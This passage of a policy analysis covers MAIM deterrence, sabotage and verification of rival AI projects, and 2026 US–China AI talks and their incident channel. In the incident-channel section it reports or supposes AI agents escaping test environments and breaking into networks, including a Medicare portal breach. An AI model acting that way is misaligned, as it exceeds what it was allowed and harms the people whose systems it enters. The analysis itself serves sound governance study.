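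False alarms are a serious danger because breakouts are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any given month that a rival has a breakout under way. An intelligence agency would detect it 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. Only about 15% of alarms would then be real, so an official who attacked after every alarm would be wrong more than five times out of six.

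Waiting is also dangerous if the breakout is real. Arnold describes how each side might believe that the other was about to attack, and so attack first. Slow progress wouldn't necessarily reduce tensions, either. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps warns of miscalculation during a long, ambiguous period before anyone builds AGI.

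### What would sabotage achieve?

Frontier AI looks easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it needs billions of dollars of hardware in sites so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy of a model. The chips have different owners, designs and locations, so an attack would probably miss many of them. MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also gives a first-hand account of war games on superintelligence in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects,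 but both carried on more slowly.

RAND's main critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions whether even effective sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state might as well race and hope that the attack fails.

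The break-even rule used earlier for cheating on a treaty also applies to sabotage. Let dominance be worth 100 to a state and holding back be worth 0. If sabotage also leaves the state at 0, the threat of it deters only if success is certain. If sabotage leaves the state at −5, because it has wasted money, the attack must have at least a 95% chance of success. At −50, the figure falls to 67%, but an attacker could impose a loss that large only by damaging things other than the AI project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the calculation, and warns that such punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation than an attack meant only to make the project fail.

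Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The threat would make the rival spend money on protection instead of research and might steer it away from a recursion towards safer methods. A rival that kept hardening its sites and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, and the extra months could be valuable for safety research, but it gives up much of the original promise that no power would dare to bid for dominance.

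### Could it stay short of war?

Sabotage between nuclear powers could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But such a threat could also deter China from attacking an American data centre, since Chinese leaders might prefer an uncertain risk of American dominance to an immediate risk of nuclear war.

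The United States could also reject the standoff. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and hide the state of its research. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

The RAND critique warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja think such critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that a state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival who threatens its project is defending itself. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

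The comparison with Iran is less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Iran also shut inspectors out after the 2025 strikes. If China or the United States reacted the same way, each later decision about whether to attack would rest on worse evidence.

The last premise, that everyone understands the arrangement, is weak at present. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that MAIM works only if decision-makers already believe in it, so one leader who doesn't could undermine it. Governments treat large training runs as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such views to change, since mutual assured destruction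 would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies also don't need a new doctrine to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The table compares the two kinds of deterrence on the points that critics dispute most.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Sensors can detect incoming missiles | Large sites are visible, but a model's abilities and small projects may not be |
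| **Red line** | A nuclear attack | A gradual move from AI-assisted to automated research |
| **Speed** | Minutes, with a response prepared in advance | Probably months or years, possibly days, with a difficult judgement to make first |
| **Recovery after attack** | Cities cannot recover in time to matter, but enough weapons survive for retaliation | Developers can restore saved models and rebuild data centres |
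| **Attribution** | Usually clear | Covert sabotage could look like a fault or someone else's work |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by this standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody knows who did it.

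The reply about attribution creates a problem, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Large training runs already break down often, as Meta's did with Llama 3. A developer used to such failures might mistake covert sabotage for another hardware fault, or blame the wrong country, and the warning would fail.

Mazarr's objection to the comparison is harder to answer. Cold War deterrence was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first when the other could still retaliate. MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. Recoverable damage may help a little, because a government that expects to rebuild has less reason to start a war over a lost data centre, but it also gives that government less reason to fear the threat.

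### Showing that no breakout is under way

Verification could reduce the pressure to attack by giving each state better evidence of what its rival is doing. In the earlier example, an alarm had only a 15% chance of being real. If inspectors could rule out most innocent explanations and cut false alarms from 5% of ordinary months to 0.5%, that chance would rise to about 65%. An honest state would also be less likely to be attacked by mistake. Delaney considers verification crucial to whether a MAIM standoff could last for years, because without it each side would be tempted to break out before the other did.

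The evidence would have to arrive in time. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that nuclear inspectors can schedule their visits using *breakout time*, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They can estimate it from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. AI has no equivalent calculation, because researchers cannot reliably predict what capabilities a given amount of computing will produce.

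Suppose that an AI breakout took six months, and that a government needed one month to assess the evidence and two to respond. Inspectors could then leave up to three months between checks. If automated research cut the breakout to three months, even continuous monitoring would leave no margin. The parties to an agreement would therefore need to shorten the time between checks as AI research sped up, and estimates like METR's would become part of the verification system. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers, which suggests that a company would be reluctant to show such material to a rival state.

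Inspectors would also need to know how much computing went to AI research and how much to customers, since a recursion could run on approved models and declared chips. They could learn this from job logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose, but deciding whether a particular programming job counts as AI research would still be difficult.

MIRI proposes moving the red line much earlier, to advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Inspectors could monitor both, and a state would have time to respond to a violation. This would mean forgoing some useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that verification could support earlier lines if a recursion proved too fast to interrupt.

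Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments won't hurry to build verification without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage is one. The threat could plausibly bring both sides to negotiate, but the inspections would have to reveal enough to reassure a rival without showing it where to strike.

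*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states can make the standoff more stable by increasing both visibility and their capacity for sabotage. Increasing visibility looks safer, because seeing that a project is peaceful reassures a rival, while a greater capacity to sabotage the project gives its owner a new reason to fear attack. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and use FlexHEG to block forbidden work on the chips themselves, so that rivals would have less need to make threats.

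### Fewer sites, larger targets

Centralised development makes a MAIM standoff easier to maintain. A few enormous sites need less inspection equipment than hundreds of small ones, and a rival can watch them more closely. Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues use this to argue against a national Manhattan Project. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised even after technology allowed them to spread it out, so that each remained exposed to the other.

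The same concentration makes a first strike more tempting. If an attack on any one site had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, a rival would have a 59% chance of disabling all of a country's sites if it had five, and less than a 0.003% chance if it had a hundred. A country with five sites could lose its whole AI industry in one attack and might attack first in a crisis to avoid that. A joint project could avoid part of this danger, since members who attacked it would damage something they partly owned, but outsiders would still have a reason to strike.

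Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might recommend forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see into AI projects and disrupt them without physical attacks. But weaker security would also help criminals and smaller states steal models, which conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*'s other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Inspections could give a rival the information it needs without making models easier for others to steal.

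Some RAND researchers would instead make AI harder to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, based on how Cold War nuclear forces became more secure. Mazarr would combine resilience with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. If neither side could win by striking first, both could wait for better evidence before acting.

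However, resilience would not stop the race, and a protected project could more easily continue a dangerous recursion after its rivals objected. Resilience would also complicate verification. Inspectors could cover many dispersed sites if the government declared them all, though each would need its own taps and power meters. Mazarr also suggests concealing parts of the AI infrastructure, and a rival could not tell whether a site was hidden for protection or for a breakout.

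## United States–China talks in 2026 and the terms of a slowdown

In 2026 the United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to limit what its developers build, but the talks are the main place where the two governments could negotiate a slowdown.

### How the talks began

The two governments had already held talks on AI in May 2024, when Biden administration officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for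 the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when officials were preparing for the new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

President Trump and Xi agreed to resume official AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

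On 28 July, before officials met, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more ambitious request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that important groups might ignore the idea until the US or Chinese government treated it as a priority. It also argued that a deal would require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust.

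In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI themselves called for a slower pace. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump at first dismissed fears about human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering to keep the United States ahead.

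Officials met anyway on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first session of the dialogue, held as part of the eighth round of trade talks.

Attaching AI to the trade talks puts it before officials who have the authority to make deals and something to offer in return. But a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt discussions about escaped AI agents. The Geneva talks showed how easily a channel can disappear when the people responsible for it leave.

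### One agreement, two vocabularies

The two governments published separate statements after Xi's visit, which ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

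The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed replacing it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

This could cause trouble in a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would ban superintelligence while leaving most of today's AI in use, but the White House also uses "SI" for ordinary chatbots. Some readers would therefore take a promise to "halt SI" to mean stopping the whole industry, while others would take it to mean stopping only something nobody has built yet.

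Defining basic terms was supposed to be an easy first step. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to attempt it, starting with terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's July article *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The published wording contains no such definition. After the leaders met again in November, Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

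The September statements commit the two governments to exchange views and to set up a way to contact each other. The statements set no compute threshold, require no inspections and do not promise to delay any model. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could eventually matter as much for AI as the new dialogue if an AI-related incident involves a warship or a military network.

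### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session planned for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described it as due. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the leaders' meeting, mentions neither a session nor the incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation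 was enough. Either way, no agreed testing method or list of reportable incidents has appeared.

What the two governments have put in writing is much narrower than what their officials have described.

| Subject | Published in writing | Known only from officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both governments' September statements | Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | Bessent's examples of what it is for |
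| Human control of AI in general | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | |
| Humans in military decisions | | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed |
| "Guardrails" | | Trump's remarks, without details |

The military understanding received the most attention. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026) noted that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

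Bessent's wording allows for very different degrees of human control. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that SI makes, and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". An officer who approves each target is involved, but an officer who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning and lets it choose its own targets until evening is also involved. The swarm might even be exempt from the limit on autonomy if its attacks don't count as "major".

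The Lima understanding was much narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise is easy to check, because a rival can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch. The Shenzhen understanding might still shape how each army designs its command systems, if the armies have received it as an order. The only evidence so far that it exists is one American official's statement.

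### What an incident channel can do

Bessent explained the channel's purpose most clearly after the September talks. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he wanted protocols for the main shared risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network. Chinese security staff would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect the US government. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could give Beijing another explanation before it retaliated.

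But a real attacker would send the same message. Suppose Beijing believes that 80% of such intrusions are accidents. Washington sends a warning after 90% of the accidents, but also sends a false one as cover in half of the deliberate attacks. A warning then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 80% to about 88%, which helps only a little. If Washington attached evidence that it could fake in only 5% of deliberate attacks, that chance would rise to about 99%.

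In the same example, if no warning came, the chance that the incident was an accident would fall to about 44%. An accident that Washington hadn't noticed would therefore look more suspicious than if the channel didn't exist.

That is a serious weakness, because governments may learn of such accidents late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding Medicare data. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). Had the portal been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have gone unused for months unless the company had told Washington. A useful channel therefore depends on domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments within hours or days.

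News reports have compared the channel with the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to install it, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Americans used it to explain why their aircraft were heading towards the Liberty, a US Navy ship that Israeli forces had attacked. The Soviets could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were flying there, and a hotline can provide that information.

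The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree until 1971 on what they had to report to each other. That year's agreement required each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. The US–China AI channel still has no such list. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify, and EconoTimes found in mid-November that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

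A crisis channel works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. A channel used every week for routine matters, such as comparing test results, would be harder to ignore in a crisis than one reserved for emergencies.

Even a channel that worked perfectly would not slow AI development. The 1963 hotline did not limit any weapons, and the Soviet arsenal went on growing for more than twenty years. A channel could make the standoff described in the last section less dangerous, because a government that had lost a data centre could ask its rival about it before striking back. But it would not help either side detect a secret intelligence recursion by the other.

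### What Beijing has asked for

Chinese officials consistently say that AI must remain under human control, a phrase Xi used in Shenzhen. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further, calling on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*.

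The strongest warning came in November from "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Two months earlier, state-backed media had treated similar warnings from Amodei as an American ploy.

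The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders would never fear AI enough to prefer the joint pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. But it doesn't bind Chinese developers. A government can also insist on "human control", in the sense that AI obeys its orders, and still try to build the most capable AI in the world as fast as possible. None of these statements includes a proposal for a compute limit or an offer to open a Chinese data centre to inspectors.

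Beijing's complaints about American policy are more specific. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (12 November 2026) accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Some Chinese experts would keep the agenda small. One, quoted by aisafetychina, considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on hypothetical incidents, shared terminology and a way to report accidents. These measures would fit easily into the existing dialogue but leave the hardest issue, the two countries' relative positions, for later.

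### The problem of second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. The obvious targets are chips and chipmaking machines, where the United States and its allies control the main bottlenecks.

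Estimates of China's lag depend on the measure. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be larger or smaller.

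A slowdown would lengthen the three-month American lead, perhaps enough to cause a diplomatic crisis. If both countries halved their pace, China would reach each new capability six months after the United States. If they spread a year's progress over a decade, as the July plan by Daniel Kokotajlo and others suggests, the lead would grow to about two and a half years. Only the United States would have each new capability during that time, including any with military uses, so an equal speed limit would favor it heavily even though the terms look fair.

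Under a common ceiling, by contrast, both countries would agree to stop at the same level of capability, and China could continue until it got there. At the current pace, the United States would lose its lead in about three months. The smaller that lead is, the less the United States gives up by accepting a ceiling, so China's recent progress may make an equal deal easier for it to accept. That progress also gives the United States a reason to prefer a speed limit.

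Suppose that leading the world in AI is worth 100 in total, that a race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, and that without a catastrophe China has a 30% chance of winning and the United States 70%. Racing is then worth 24 to China (80% of 30) and 56 to the United States (80% of 70). A safe agreement would leave the full 100 to divide, for instance through limits on compute or access to each other's models. Both sides would gain from any deal that gave the United States between 56 and 76 and China the rest.

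Now suppose throttling would cut China's chance of winning to 15%. Racing becomes worth 12 to China and 68 to the United States, so a deal acceptable to both has to give the United States between 68 and 88.

The threat has improved the terms for Washington but has not widened the range of possible deals, which is still the 20 that both countries would save by avoiding a catastrophe. If neither government believed in the danger, throttling would create room for a deal only if it did enough economic damage that both wanted to avoid it. The threat could also backfire, because a United States that expected an 85% chance of winning would have less reason to accept the mutual deal that Goldstein and Salib want.

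China can also restrict exports. ABC News reports that Beijing imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and that these controls reduced supplies to the United States and other countries. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it considered appropriate levels. The two governments have extended their trade truce only into January 2027, so a serious American threat could restart a trade war that both have spent a year trying to contain.

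A threat also has to leave the other side a way to avoid the punishment. Tightening chip controls just before a summit, with no offer to loosen them in return for restraint, gives Beijing little reason to slow down. Washington would have come closer to what Goldstein and Salib recommend if it had named the Chinese commitments that would lead it to relax the controls. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip export controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle.

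The three-month lag is mixed evidence about leverage. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese developers have stayed close behind, which suggests that they might also survive tighter limits. However, benchmark scores don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. If progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI researchers in parallel, China's much smaller computing capacity will be a greater disadvantage than it has been so far.

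Openly released models complicate any bargain. Chinese developers can't take back a model that people around the world have downloaded, and American companies that slowed down would have to compete with it. Washington would probably ask for limits on such releases, while Beijing would point out that they are one of the few areas where China leads.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has tried to write rules that the United States could adopt by itself. In September he argued that slowing the frontier would require cooperation with China, and also that China should be kept from becoming the dominant AI power. His November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", proposed American legislation with five main parts:

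- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models;
- evaluators would work inside the laboratories;
- the government could block risky training;
- a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period targets the step that worries people most, where each generation of AI helps create the next one faster. During the wait, testers could look for dangerous behaviour in the new model before it influenced anything that came after it.

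Raschka puts the Chinese lag at three months, so a waiting period of 60 to 90 days could erase most or all of the American lead if American companies stopped work and Chinese companies didn't. American companies would lose less than that because they could keep working with their older models, but they would lose time again with every major new model. According to the Straits Times, Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

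Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) reports a different objection from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were trying to shape the law to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is partly plausible, since Anthropic can afford resident evaluators far more easily than a small rival could. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because the companies with the strongest models would have to wait. Anthropic's motives, whatever they are, don't show whether the rules would make AI safer.

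A matching Chinese rule would solve the competitive problem if the United States could verify compliance. Verifying this would be harder than checking a limit on training compute, because the model and the chips might both be legal even when the work they were being used for was not. The current pilots test simpler claims.

### A joint paper on checking promises

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions on AI safety, published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that each could check. It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

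The labels correspond fairly well to the methods covered earlier. Inspectors, embedded evaluators and staff interviews are forms of oversight. Cryptographic records and re-run workloads come closer to proof. Network taps, power meters and secure chips are part of a data centre's infrastructure. Like the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, the approaches can compensate for one another's weaknesses.

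Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms differ in maturity, and expect that finding arrangements both the United States and China would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the technology in a way that both would trust.

The paper's method also shows which of the year's promises could be checked. "AI must always remain under human control" is too vague to check. "No AI will carry out major military operations autonomously" is more specific, but the evidence would be inside military command systems that neither country will open to inspection. "No company used its new model for AI research in the first 75 days" could be checked in principle, if the parties defined "AI research" and could trust the logs.

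An incident report is easier still. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an intrusion came from an escaped agent. If a tap had been recording hashes of the company's traffic, the company could hand over the matching messages and show that nobody had altered them. The messages might reveal what instructions the agent had received, although they couldn't rule out instructions sent by another route. Both sides would have to agree on a record format and a neutral place to examine the data, but neither would have to give up a lead or accept a limit on training. Bessent's officials and their Chinese counterparts could try this on an invented incident at their next session.
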